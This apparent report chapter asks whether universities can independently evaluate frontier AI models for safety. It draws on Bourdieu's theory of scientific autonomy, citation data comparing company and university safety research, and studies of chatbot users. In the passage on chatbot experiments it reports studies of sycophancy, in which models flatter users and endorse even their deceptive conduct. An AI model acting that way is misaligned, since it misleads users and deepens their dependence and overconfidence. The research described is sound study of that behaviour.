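# Universities as an independent centre of AI safety research

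## The case for universities as an independent judge of AI safety

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm, through misuse or unintended behaviour, and how to prevent it. Four kinds of organisation do most of it: the companies that build the most capable models, universities, government institutes that test advanced models, and nonprofit evaluators. The companies do much of the most influential work, often on their own products. Some academics and open-source advocates therefore argue that universities should independently judge those products, and that the rules for showing a model is safe should be based on university research.

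### Models, tests and standards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Companies develop nearly all of these models. Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to what a user types. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called "open-weight", and anyone with suitable hardware can run, inspect and alter them. Other developers keep the weights private, so outsiders can only send the model questions over the internet and read its answers, on terms the company sets.

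All of this takes compute, or processing power. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many operations in parallel. Researchers often measure compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the main kinds. The cheapest are automated. The model answers a set of questions, and a second model marks the answers against a rubric written by experts. In agent evaluations, testers give the model software tools and a long task to complete alone. In red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand for dangerous abilities or ways around its safeguards. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and how well others do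 it with ordinary tools such as internet search. An automated run takes a few days, while full red teaming can take several weeks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. SWE-bench, for instance, consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and a model's score is the share it fixes.

A safety standard is a shared rule about what a developer must show and how. One form is the capability threshold, which the AI Security Institute defines as an ability that points to severe risk, that testers can measure, and that should trigger some protective action. For example, the threshold might be the ability to break into a defended computer network without human help, and the action might be to strengthen safeguards before release. Testers could check for this ability with a "capture the flag" exercise, a format the institute uses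 extensively. They hide a piece of data, the flag, in a target computer system, then record whether the model finds it. The institute wants to settle in advance which results would put a model over the threshold. It matters who designs the exercises, because a company that wrote its own could choose ones its model was likely to fail, and so stay below the threshold.

### Who controls what

Companies hold the models, the records of how they trained them, the data on how people use them, and most of the compute. They also decide which outsiders get access. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers share non-public information with outsiders, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. OpenAI lists three kinds of outside assessment: independent evaluations in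 areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of its own methods, and probing by subject experts. But the main assessment is still done in-house. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams assess first a model's capabilities and then the measures meant to contain them. Outside assessors can complement either stage where the developer thinks it appropriate.

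Universities control academic appointments, though not the frontier models, and their staff largely choose what to study and when to publish. Tenure, which makes a professor hard to dismiss, protects those choices. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) traces the authority of academics to shared practices such as peer review, open methods and organised scepticism. Under those practices, other researchers in the field, not an employer, decide whether a result stands.

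A government AI institute can draw on national security expertise that professors and charities lack, and its findings go straight to officials. The British institute began to build its team in November 2023 and tests some models before release by arrangement with their developers, but such arrangements are fragile. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the two companies might not submit new models to the institute, which would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

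Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio control their own methods and employ testing specialists, but they too need the companies' consent to examine anything beyond public products. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised that same September to embed independent evaluators inside their labs with "employee-like" privileges, but it still describes independent evaluation as reliant on the goodwill of a few companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that credible embedding would require full editorial control, several evaluators with differing viewpoints, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of a company's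 own highly privileged staff. Many signatories are professors, including Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, all signing in a personal capacity. The four kinds of body are separate institutions, but a fairly small group of people moves among them.

### The argument in six premises

The claim is that universities can judge frontier models independently of the companies that build them and provide a basis for safety standards that those companies do not control. It rests on six premises, which the following sections test in turn.

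1. The people who judge a model should not gain when it passes.
2. Researchers whose peers judge their work ask questions, and publish results, that companies would not.
3. Universities can get enough compute.
4. University researchers can examine the models that matter and publish without permission.
5. Their people and centres do not depend on the companies they judge.
6. Regulators and developers will adopt what they produce.

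The fullest arguments for this role come from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), a research and policy institute, and from Nithya Ruff, who chairs the board of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts widely used open-source software. *From Campus to Community Part One* (2026), which opens Ruff's four-part series from July 2026, says the series grew out of a speech at Berkeley. Both advocates have an interest in the outcome, since HAI belongs to a university that would benefit from more public money for academic AI, and Ruff's foundation would like to host the tools that academics build.

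AI companies have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own systems. Ruff (2026) argues in *From Campus to Community Part 3* that the public has no reason to trust a grade that a vendor gives itself. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, made the same complaint at a Stanford HAI workshop, saying that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). The problem can arise even when outsiders run the test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Meta entered a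 version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on the LM Arena leaderboard that it had tuned for conversational style and that differed substantially from the version it released to the public.

So far, this reasoning supports using an outside judge, but not specifically a university. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) starts from the same point, that companies cannot audit their own accounts or approve their own drugs, and adds that regulators rarely have the expertise to design good tests. It proposes combining the judgement of independent professionals with automated scoring. Brundage and colleagues also reject self-grading and propose an industry of private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit.

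The argument for universities in particular therefore depends heavily on the second premise, about what academics will ask and publish. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by Stanford HAI's three co-directors and Christopher Manning, argues that universities can put openness first because shareholder returns and product launches are not their main business. It contrasts this with the companies' retreat from publication, citing six-month embargoes on papers at Google DeepMind and deep cuts to Meta's fundamental research unit. Ruff argues that following a deployed system for years to learn its effects on society does not fit a budget built around quarterly earnings, and that the relevant knowledge of law, medicine and economics is in university departments. Both arguments rest on the old idea that a scientific field does its best work when its own members decide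 what counts as good, which the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called autonomy.

The advocates are asking for computing power that universities mostly lack. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) says that no university in the world could build a frontier system on a par with industry's, and calls on governments to keep investing. Ruff's *From Campus to Community Part Two* (2026) describes researchers leaving for company salaries and hardware, and puts industry's share of notable models above 90 percent in 2025. The premise is easier to defend if universities judge models without also trying to build them. Chesterman and Loy say that universities cannot compete at the frontier but would be the "obvious hosts" for public evaluation of the models that scientists use. They add that consortia might pool the computing power no single university can afford.

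The claim about access is similarly conditional. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman et al., 2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers who tested its systems in good faith. Some companies' terms of service forbade such testing outright. The paper proposes that developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow set rules.

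The advocates say least about whether academics are independent of the companies. Ruff treats neutrality as what makes a university's evaluations worth adopting, yet she also recommends replacing some of the federal funding now under pressure with industry money passed through foundations. She reasons that using a foundation reduces the conflicts of interest that make direct deals between companies and universities difficult. A rule against all ties would be hard to keep anyway. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls a blanket ban on evaluators with past connections to a frontier developer impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the expertise.

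Ruff cites precedents for adoption. Academic researchers created MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench, benchmarks that developers worldwide now use to measure what their models can do. Justin Cappos and his students at New York University produced TUF and in-toto, tools that protect software from tampering on its way to users, and these became industry standards once a foundation took over their governance. These examples show that companies will use academic work when it suits them. But none of the three benchmarks was designed to measure safety, and a company that adopts one does not accept a limit on what it may release.

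### The view that only insiders know enough

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the opposing view bluntly on American television in May 2023: "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" (*Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, Fortune, 2023). He was arguing against early regulation and wanted the leading companies to agree on limits among themselves, but his claim, if true, would apply to professors as much as to officials. By December 2024 he had softened his position, saying that government had a role and that technologists should not be the only ones to decide (Fortune, 2024).

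A more careful form of the view concerns where knowledge of frontier models comes from. People inside a lab see a model's failures during training, the versions that are never released, and the ways large numbers of customers misuse the finished product, while an outside researcher first sees the model on release day. The gap shows up in the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Company staff said they had watched one sceptical argument after another turn out false over several years, and one participant thought academics "less clued in" than many politicians. More sceptical interviewees said that labs beholden to investors have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) were also divided. One called it "very problematic" to assume that the labs know best because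 they have the best scientists, while another noted a prejudice among AI safety researchers that little good work comes from traditional academia. The study acknowledges that industry has a real advantage in data and talent.

Schmidt's remark conflates two kinds of ignorance, lack of skill and lack of information. Computer science departments train many of the people the labs hire, so the charge that they lack skill is weak. Lack of information is a more serious problem, but the companies cause much of it by withholding information, sometimes for good reason. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They conclude that companies should give outside experts access under controlled conditions, as they do with financial auditors.

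Academics fit that role awkwardly. Brundage and colleagues suggest, as one control, showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on company premises, under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. A professor who signs one learns what insiders know but gives up some of the freedom to publish that makes a university attractive as a judge. The terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter are meant to reduce that loss. Companies would have a limited time to request redactions, and could do so only to protect interests such as intellectual property, personal privacy and security.

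## What independence means in science

Bourdieu, who taught at the Collège de France, wanted to know how scientists produce knowledge that others can rely on when they compete for jobs and fame like anyone else. He gave his answer in *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès* (1975), an essay on what makes science different from other social worlds. He returned to it in his last lecture course, published in Spanish as *El oficio de científico* (2003) and in English as *Science of Science and Reflexivity* (2004). His account suits the question of who should judge AI models because it does not assume that professors are more honest than company staff.

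### Fields and scientific capital

Bourdieu used "field" to mean a social world with its own rules, such as art or law, where people compete for something that matters mainly to the other competitors. In science, they compete for scientific authority, which he defined as technical ability and social power together. A physicist with authority can solve hard problems, and she also influences which problems her colleagues think are worth solving.

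Scientific capital is the authority a researcher has built up. Bourdieu (1991), in *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason*, divided it into two kinds. One comes from competitors, when they accept that she has solved a problem they consider important. The other comes from an institution, which can make her a dean or put her in charge of a laboratory. In practice the two mix. In his lectures, Bourdieu cited evidence that a physicist's university affects how often her papers are cited.

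On this account, competition produces reliable results because only other specialists can assess a researcher's work, and they are also her rivals. They have little reason to praise it without checking. Bourdieu (1976), in *O campo científico*, added that a scientist who appeals to an authority outside the field loses the respect of those inside it. His example, taken from the physicist Fred Reif, was the editor of an American physics journal who announced that he would reject any paper whose contents had already appeared in the daily press. In *Science of Science and Reflexivity*, Bourdieu based his whole defence of scientific reason on the fact that scientists' main clients are "their most rigorous and vigorous competitors".

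Scientific independence does not require individual scientists to be impartial. Bourdieu compared science to a republic whose citizens are "virtuous because they have a vested interest in virtue". *In Praise of Sociology*, a speech published by Social Science Space in 2013, describes exclusion by colleagues as the penalty for a sociologist who gives in to worldly temptations, especially those of journalism. This exclusion is a terrible sanction for her, even if the public never notices it.

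### Autonomy and heteronomy

The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, the degree to which outside powers such as companies, donors or the state, rather than a field's own members, decide what counts as good work. Bourdieu's use of "autonomy" differs from an older meaning, which Sapiro (2019) traces to the sociology of professions. In that older sense, autonomy is a profession's right, recognised by the state, to govern itself. Bourdieu would call a profession heteronomous if its members worked to please whoever paid them, even if it kept that right.

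Bourdieu described autonomy as something scientists win gradually and can always lose. The difficulty of entering a field helps protect its autonomy. After Newton made physics mathematical, educated amateurs found it increasingly hard to take part. In the eighteenth century the Abbé Nollet still insisted on his right to offer an opinion, and in the nineteenth Maxwell's mathematics shut out even Michael Faraday. The barrier was unfair to some able people, but it meant that a growing share of a physics paper's readers could find its mistakes.

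Outside pressure usually works indirectly. According to Politika, an online encyclopedia, Bourdieu held that economic and social conditions affect a work through the competition among the people who produce such works. A company can influence research without telling a professor what to conclude, by paying for some topics and hiring the students who work on them. Other researchers will notice which choices lead to jobs.

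This is also why a field tends to split into two poles. Governments and companies want techniques and reassurance from scientists, and can offer money, posts or publicity in return. Some researchers gain more by accepting these offers than by competing for their colleagues' approval, so they have what Bourdieu calls "an interest in heteronomy". They sit on expert committees, supply the powerful with useful doctrines, or take their case straight to the public. Researchers at the other, autonomous pole write for other researchers. In his lectures, Bourdieu added that those with the least standing among their peers are the most likely to call in outside powers to win scientific arguments. He named this tendency after Andrei Zhdanov, who policed Soviet culture under Stalin.

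By 2001 Bourdieu thought that outside interests were gaining influence over medicine, biotechnology and genetics, where results were worth the most money. He cited an American company that had tried to stop the publication of an article showing that its HIV vaccine did not work. He also described a slower process, in which public funding falls short and scientists who concede as little as possible to commercial demands fall behind large, almost industrial teams.

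Autonomy can also isolate researchers. Powerful people are happy to leave researchers alone if those researchers talk only to one another, and Bourdieu called such freedom a "gilded cage". A university group that proved theorems about hypothetical AI systems could be entirely autonomous yet unable to tell a regulator whether a particular model was safe to release.

### What universities would need

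AI safety research faces the kind of outside demand Bourdieu had in mind. Companies want evidence that their products are safe, and governments want advice they can act on. For universities to be the autonomous pole of the field, academics would have to earn their posts and reputations by convincing other researchers, whether or not a company liked the result. They would need shared methods demanding enough that a careless evaluation would embarrass its author. Rival researchers would need the models and compute to repeat one another's experiments. Academics would also have to ask some questions whose answers could cost a company money, or the field would be well supported but not independent.

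Working at a university does not guarantee independence. A professor who spends most of her time advising a company is near the heteronomous pole, while a company scientist who publishes work that rivals can check may be closer to the autonomous one.

Many of the people best able to criticise AI safety papers work for AI companies. If they review the papers and hire the best students, peer judgement comes partly from companies. Bourdieu noted that university physicists built a discipline with its own journals, meetings and medals, alongside a profession that served industry. AI safety is less clearly divided, and people move between universities and companies.

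The companies could also gain influence over what counts as good research. Bourdieu observed that the heads of large scientific organisations tend to define proper science as work that needs large budgets and advanced equipment, because they have both. The equivalent in AI safety would be a consensus that only experiments on the largest models are serious. This would suit the companies that own those models, and it would be difficult to challenge because it might be correct for some questions.

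### Four kinds of independence

Autonomy is a property of a whole field, but to decide how far to trust one researcher's verdict on one model, it helps to separate four kinds of independence.

Financial independence concerns who pays for a researcher's salary, students and computing, and who could stop paying. People have long linked it with trust. In his lectures, Bourdieu drew on Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's historical work on early air-pump experiments. Gentlemen were considered credible witnesses to these experiments because they were thought to depend on nobody for money or orders. Servants could watch the same experiments, but their word carried less weight.

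Independence of access means being able to examine a model without its developer's consent. A company that can close a researcher's account has power over her even if it has never paid her. Independence of access is separate from how much she can see, since a company may give her extensive access and keep the right to withdraw it.

Independence of agenda is about who chooses the research questions. Suppose a company pays for an honest study of whether its chatbot helps people make weapons, and nobody pays for a study of whether lonely users become dependent on it. Even if everything the researchers publish is true, the public will still get a lopsided picture of the chatbot's risks.

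Independence of career concerns who decides on the researcher's next job. It is the hardest of the four to observe because it depends on the future. A doctoral student who hopes to join a company has received nothing from it that she could disclose, yet she may hesitate to publish a paper that would annoy its managers.

A researcher can have one kind of independence and lack another. A tenured professor with a company grant has a secure job but depends on the company for part of her budget. A student with a public scholarship doesn't rely on a company for funding, but she may need a company's permission to run her experiments.

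### Neutrality and competence

Independence is also different from neutrality. A researcher is independent of a company if it cannot reward or punish her, and neutral if she has no preference about the result. A professor who campaigns for a halt to AI development may be independent of the companies without being neutral. A hired tester may not care how a model performs, but he is not independent, because he could lose the next contract if his report is harsh.

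Bourdieu doubted that neutral judges existed. He argued that scientists fight over the criteria for good work as well as the work itself, so anyone who applies the criteria has already taken a side. He went further about the social sciences, calling neutrality there a fiction that helps pass off the dominant view of society as science. His answer to partiality was open criticism by people with different interests. The remedy for dependence instead involves changing who pays, who grants access and who hires. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions address both problems, since differing viewpoints among evaluators reduce partiality and protection from retaliation reduces dependence.

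Competence, the skill to do the work, is a third matter. In Bourdieu's account it supports autonomy, because he treats skill as a requirement for entering a field. If researchers cannot tell a good evaluation from a bad one, they have little basis for resisting a company or a minister who claims to know better.

### Three researchers

Three invented examples show that a researcher can have some of these qualities and lack others. Amin works for an AI company and studies its closed model, with full access to the weights, training records and unreleased versions. Berg, a professor who has never had any tie to an AI company, studies the same model using only what the company has published about it. Costa is also a professor. She worked for Amin's company until three years ago, owns no shares in it and mentions the job in every paper. She now studies an open-weight model from another developer.

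| | Money | Access | Agenda | Career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin | The company pays her | Full, but the company can end it | The company sets the questions | The company decides on promotion |
| Berg | His university pays him | Published documents only | His own, within what the documents can answer | His university decides |
| Costa | Her university pays her; the company used to | Full and permanent, but to a different model | Her own, within what an open-weight model can answer | Her university decides, though she could go back |

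Which of them is the best judge depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know whether the closed model showed a dangerous ability during training would have to ask Amin, the only one of the three who has seen the records. Berg is well placed to judge whether the company's published safety report supports its conclusions. He can point out that a test had too few trials or lacked a comparison group, and he has no employer to protect. Costa is the best source on whether a certain kind of safeguard is easy to remove. Anyone can download the same weights and repeat her experiment, so readers need not rely on her character or employment history. But her result may not carry over to the closed model, and readers might wonder whether she is harder on her old employer's competitor.

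A single score would hide these differences. Suppose a regulator gave Amin, Berg and Costa 0, 1 or 2 points each for knowledge of the closed model, and the same for freedom from the company that made it. Amin might get 2 and 0, Berg 0 and 2, and Costa 1 and 1. If both qualities count equally, all three tie. If knowledge counts for slightly more, the order is Amin, Costa, Berg, and if freedom counts for slightly more, the order reverses. The points are made up, but the same problem arises whenever one person is ahead on one quality and another is ahead on a different one. Their ranking then depends on the weights, and the right weights change with the question.

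### Does independence cost competence?

One objection to the first premise, that the people who judge a model should not gain when it passes, is that this rule favours judges who know little. A regulator who excluded everyone with a tie would be left with a panel of people like Berg. They would miss dangers that Amin could have quickly pointed out, and might raise alarms about harmless behaviour.

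Part of the reply is that the premise excludes only people who stand to gain now, which is fewer people than the objection implies. Costa, for example, kept her skills when she left the company, and her salary no longer depends on its success.

Insiders and outsiders also tend to make different kinds of mistake. Suppose a regulator averages several judges' estimates of how risky a model is. Each estimate contains a bias *b* that all the judges share, and an individual error with variance *σ*². If the individual errors are unrelated, the expected squared error of the average of *n* judges is *b*² + *σ*²/*n*. Using ten judges instead of one cuts the second term to a tenth but leaves the first unchanged. So if every judge works for the company and leans towards passing the model, adding more such judges does not reduce that bias.

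This reply is weaker if ten outsiders all read the same company report, because whatever the company left out will mislead them all in the same direction, which may well favour the company. So the objection is a strong argument for giving independent judges access, rather than for leaving the verdict to Amin's employer, whose staff know more but have a reason to be lenient.

A regulator could also combine the three. Amin could supply the training records, Costa could rerun the analysis, and Berg could look for gaps in the reasoning. Bourdieu met a similar problem in the study of science, where leading scientists had no time to analyse their own world and sociologists lacked the technical knowledge. He thought only teams could combine the two skills, and only if both sides had an interest in cooperating, which he admitted was close to utopian.

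### Universities have masters too

The other objection is that universities are not free either, since they depend on governments and many also depend on private donors. Bourdieu accepted much of this. He counted state bureaucracies among the powers from which science had partly won its autonomy, but he also credited them with guaranteeing the minimum conditions for its independence.

He also explained why some disciplines are more exposed than others. Mathematicians and historians need little equipment and can spend most of their time on research. Physicists need machines such as the Berkeley cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, and have to compete for money to build and run them. The officials who distribute that money can end up settling scientific disputes they are not best placed to judge. AI safety researchers who need a lot of compute are in the same position as physicists.

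One reply is that having a funder matters less than what the funder wants. The premise is about those who gain when a model passes a safety test, and a ministry that pays for a mathematics department does not. But some funders do have a stake in the result, such as a government that wants its own country's AI companies to win or whose army plans to buy the model, or a donor who owns shares in the developer.

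A professor usually has several sources of support. If a foundation withdraws a grant because it disliked a paper, she still has her salary and can apply elsewhere, whereas a company employee who loses her employer's support may lose her salary and research funding at once. This protection is weaker when public and private funders cut back together, or when only one of them can supply the compute she needs. Her tenure also doesn't protect the doctoral students and junior researchers in her group, who will soon be looking for jobs.

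Academics can also put pressure on one another. Bourdieu pointed out that journals favour work that fits the accepted methods, which can discourage researchers from submitting anything else. A university could be free of every company and still neglect an important danger because studying it would not help anyone get tenure. Bourdieu was a professor with an interest in academic freedom, and he supported his theory mainly with historical cases. Those cases make it plausible that competition among scientists can correct errors, but do not establish that it will in a young field where one side owns most of the equipment.

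## What university researchers contribute to AI safety

The second premise, which draws on Bourdieu's idea of autonomy, is that academics, who answer to their peers, should ask questions and publish results that companies would not. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check on this premise by comparing what universities and companies had published. The researchers belong to the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, and want companies to release more data on how people use AI.

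### Papers and citations

Strauss and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text or images. They counted 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, which they defined broadly to include bias, privacy and the effects of finished products as well as training models to behave well.

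The researchers first searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model". OpenAlex held no papers from Anthropic, so they copied Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites. They then picked out papers containing words such as "safety", "bias" or "alignment", and used an OpenAI model to discard false matches and sort the rest into eight topics. Finally, they divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. For example, if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited the company with half the paper and half its citations.

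Across all generative AI, the universities published 3,578 papers, which averaged 22 citations each, while the companies published 1,527, which averaged 78. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. The companies' averages differed widely, with OpenAI at 278 citations a paper and Microsoft at 32, barely more than the University of Washington's 30.

In safety, too, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities, although the universities wrote more papers, 438 against 255 after credit was divided. Safety also made up a larger share of the companies' published work, 16 percent against 12 percent for the universities.

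Companies might simply work on more popular topics. To allow for this, Strauss and colleagues fitted a regression to all the generative AI papers, not only those on safety. It estimated *p*, a paper's chance of being among the most-cited 1 percent:

logit(*p*) = *β*₀ + *β*(topic) + *γ*(institution) + *δ*(topic, institution)

Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), "institution" means company or university, and the last term lets the corporate advantage vary by topic. The chance was no more than 1 or 2 percent for university papers and reached about 9 percent for company papers. Strauss and colleagues call this a 4.5-fold increase in the odds, but 4.5 is the ratio of the probabilities, 9 and 2 percent, and the ratio of the odds is about 4.8.

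### What a citation shows

Judged by citations, companies have had more influence than universities on how the field thinks about safety, which is a problem for anyone who hopes universities will set its standards. But a citation shows only that another researcher found a use for a paper, not that the paper is right or that its author was free to report a bad result. Researchers cite a company's paper because its training method works or because they used its model, whatever they think of the company.

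A few papers can also determine citation totals. Strauss and colleagues found that their data had missed OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, more than they counted for all 607 of MIT's papers. Including that one paper would have widened the corporate lead. They also note that their figures don't measure originality. Academics often establish a basic idea that companies later refine, and the citations may go to the refined version.

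A more basic weakness of citations as evidence about the second premise is that they favour crowded topics, since only people who work on something related will cite a paper. If companies steer a field away from a question, the few academics who still study it will look unimportant. Each group's choice of topics is therefore better evidence than its citation count.

### The topics companies neglect

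Company safety research concentrated on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and on testing and evaluation. Both mostly deal with a model before its release. Strauss and colleagues concluded that only academics still gave attention to ethics and bias, which covers unjustified differences in how models treat people by race, gender or income.

They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight risky subjects, such as "clinician" for medicine and "sycophancy" for effects on users' behaviour. Only 6 percent of university papers and 4 percent of company papers matched. The table gives their counts and, because the universities published more papers, rates calculated from their totals.

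| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

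These figures support the premise less than the headline does. Universities devoted about three times as large a share of their output to misinformation as companies did. The gap in medicine was almost as large, but only about a quarter of the medical papers were about safety. Companies paid more attention to accuracy, perhaps because customers complain about errors. Both groups paid about equally little attention to persuasion, flattery and other effects on behaviour, and the sample included no papers from either on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

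Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' choices partly on commercial pressure and partly on a philosophy that treats the model itself as the main danger. They think this philosophy later spread to academic centres. The universities' neglect also has a practical explanation, since academics without the companies' records of what users say to chatbots have to find another way to study the effects.

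The comparison covers only published work, so a company may have studied a risk without publishing the results. Publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. But it also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington, so corporate secrecy cannot fully explain the decline.

Commercial pressure inside AI companies has probably grown. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial aims. He thought staying insulated would be harder now.

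### Three experiments on chatbot users

Several university groups have since begun to fill one of the gaps identified in that comparison by running experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), mostly at Stanford, published *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in *Science*. They first compared how 11 models and people responded to users who described their own conduct. The models endorsed the conduct about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. The researchers then ran experiments with more than 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became surer they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering model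 more and were more willing to use it again. A company that made its chatbot less flattering might therefore lose customers, so companies had little commercial reason to look for this result.

At New York University, Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments for *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), in which more than 3,000 people discussed political topics with chatbots that agreed with them or challenged them. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased. The two research groups used different subjects and measures, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

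Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied the cause of sycophancy in 2023. They reported that models tend to give agreeable answers over better ones, probably because people rate agreeable answers highly in training. The university experiments measured how sycophancy affects people.

The third experiment counts against a strict version of the premise. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Most of the researchers were at the MIT Media Lab, but several worked for OpenAI, whose product they were testing. A company can therefore help produce an unwelcome result, at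 least when its managers agree to the project.

### Oversight, neutrality and doubt

*Studying People to Study AI*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Toronto and McGill, suggests why universities are well suited to such experiments. The researchers surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17. A policy manager at a nonprofit said she paid for student fellowships at universities because universities offer ethical oversight and neutrality. Universities normally require a review board to approve research on people, but interviewees from nonprofits and industry said their sectors often have no formal equivalent.

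Two interviewees cited Facebook as a warning. In an experiment published in 2014, the company changed the emotional content of users' news feeds to test whether this affected their moods. But two of the paper's three authors were from universities, so a link to academia does not guarantee good oversight.

One student put doubts about academic work down partly to prejudice among AI safety researchers, but weak research methods also give some grounds for them. The manager who praised academic neutrality still thought that existing experiments on people's use of AI were badly designed and poorly controlled. A university researcher said that some studies of people cannot answer the questions they were designed to address.

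The interviews cannot show how common either view is, because only a few interviewees expressed each one. Fourteen of the 17 interviewees were academics and only one worked in industry. Those who agreed to talk were probably also more enthusiastic than most about research with human participants.

### An older argument about academia

AI safety researchers were arguing about how much universities contributed well before ChatGPT, often on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a pseudonymous writer called technicalities made rough estimates suggesting that academics in neighbouring fields contributed an amount at least comparable to the whole effort by effective altruists. One commenter disagreed, crediting effective altruists with about 70 percent of the work by value, and said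 that most academic safety researchers had advisers with little useful to say about safety.

PabloAMC (2022) resumed the dispute in *The role of academia in AI Safety*, arguing that AI safety should become a respected academic field. Universities could train newcomers, and the need to publish would force people to turn vague worries into concrete problems. PabloAMC added that the world relies on academia to tell "knowledge from quackery".

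Several commenters on *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that the need to publish would do harm because it leads academics to choose small problems they can solve quickly with current systems and to neglect the central difficulties. One predicted that academia might solve alignment in 100 years when the world needed an answer in 10. Another expected universities to accept money for safety posts and then relabel their professors' existing work as safety research.

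They also disagreed about academia's record. One pointed out that Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic had led much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. PabloAMC replied that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's individual decisions. Both were right about their examples, which suggests that academia's contribution depends on the kind of research.

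*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, by a doctoral student in Amsterdam, later argued that academia's share would grow regardless of the forum's opinion, because academia already had most of the researchers and most of the conventional funding. None of these writers had systematic data on the quality of academic safety work. Their complaints about incentives were more specific, and the 2026 survey provides some evidence on those.

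### Time, novelty and thesis-sized projects

Academics gain standing by publishing new work, but safety research often requires repeating old experiments. When a company replaces its chatbot, someone should rerun last year's experiment on the new version, but journal editors may see little novelty in that. Doctoral students also need projects they can finish alone or in a small group before their funding ends, which rules out a study that follows chatbot users for ten years.

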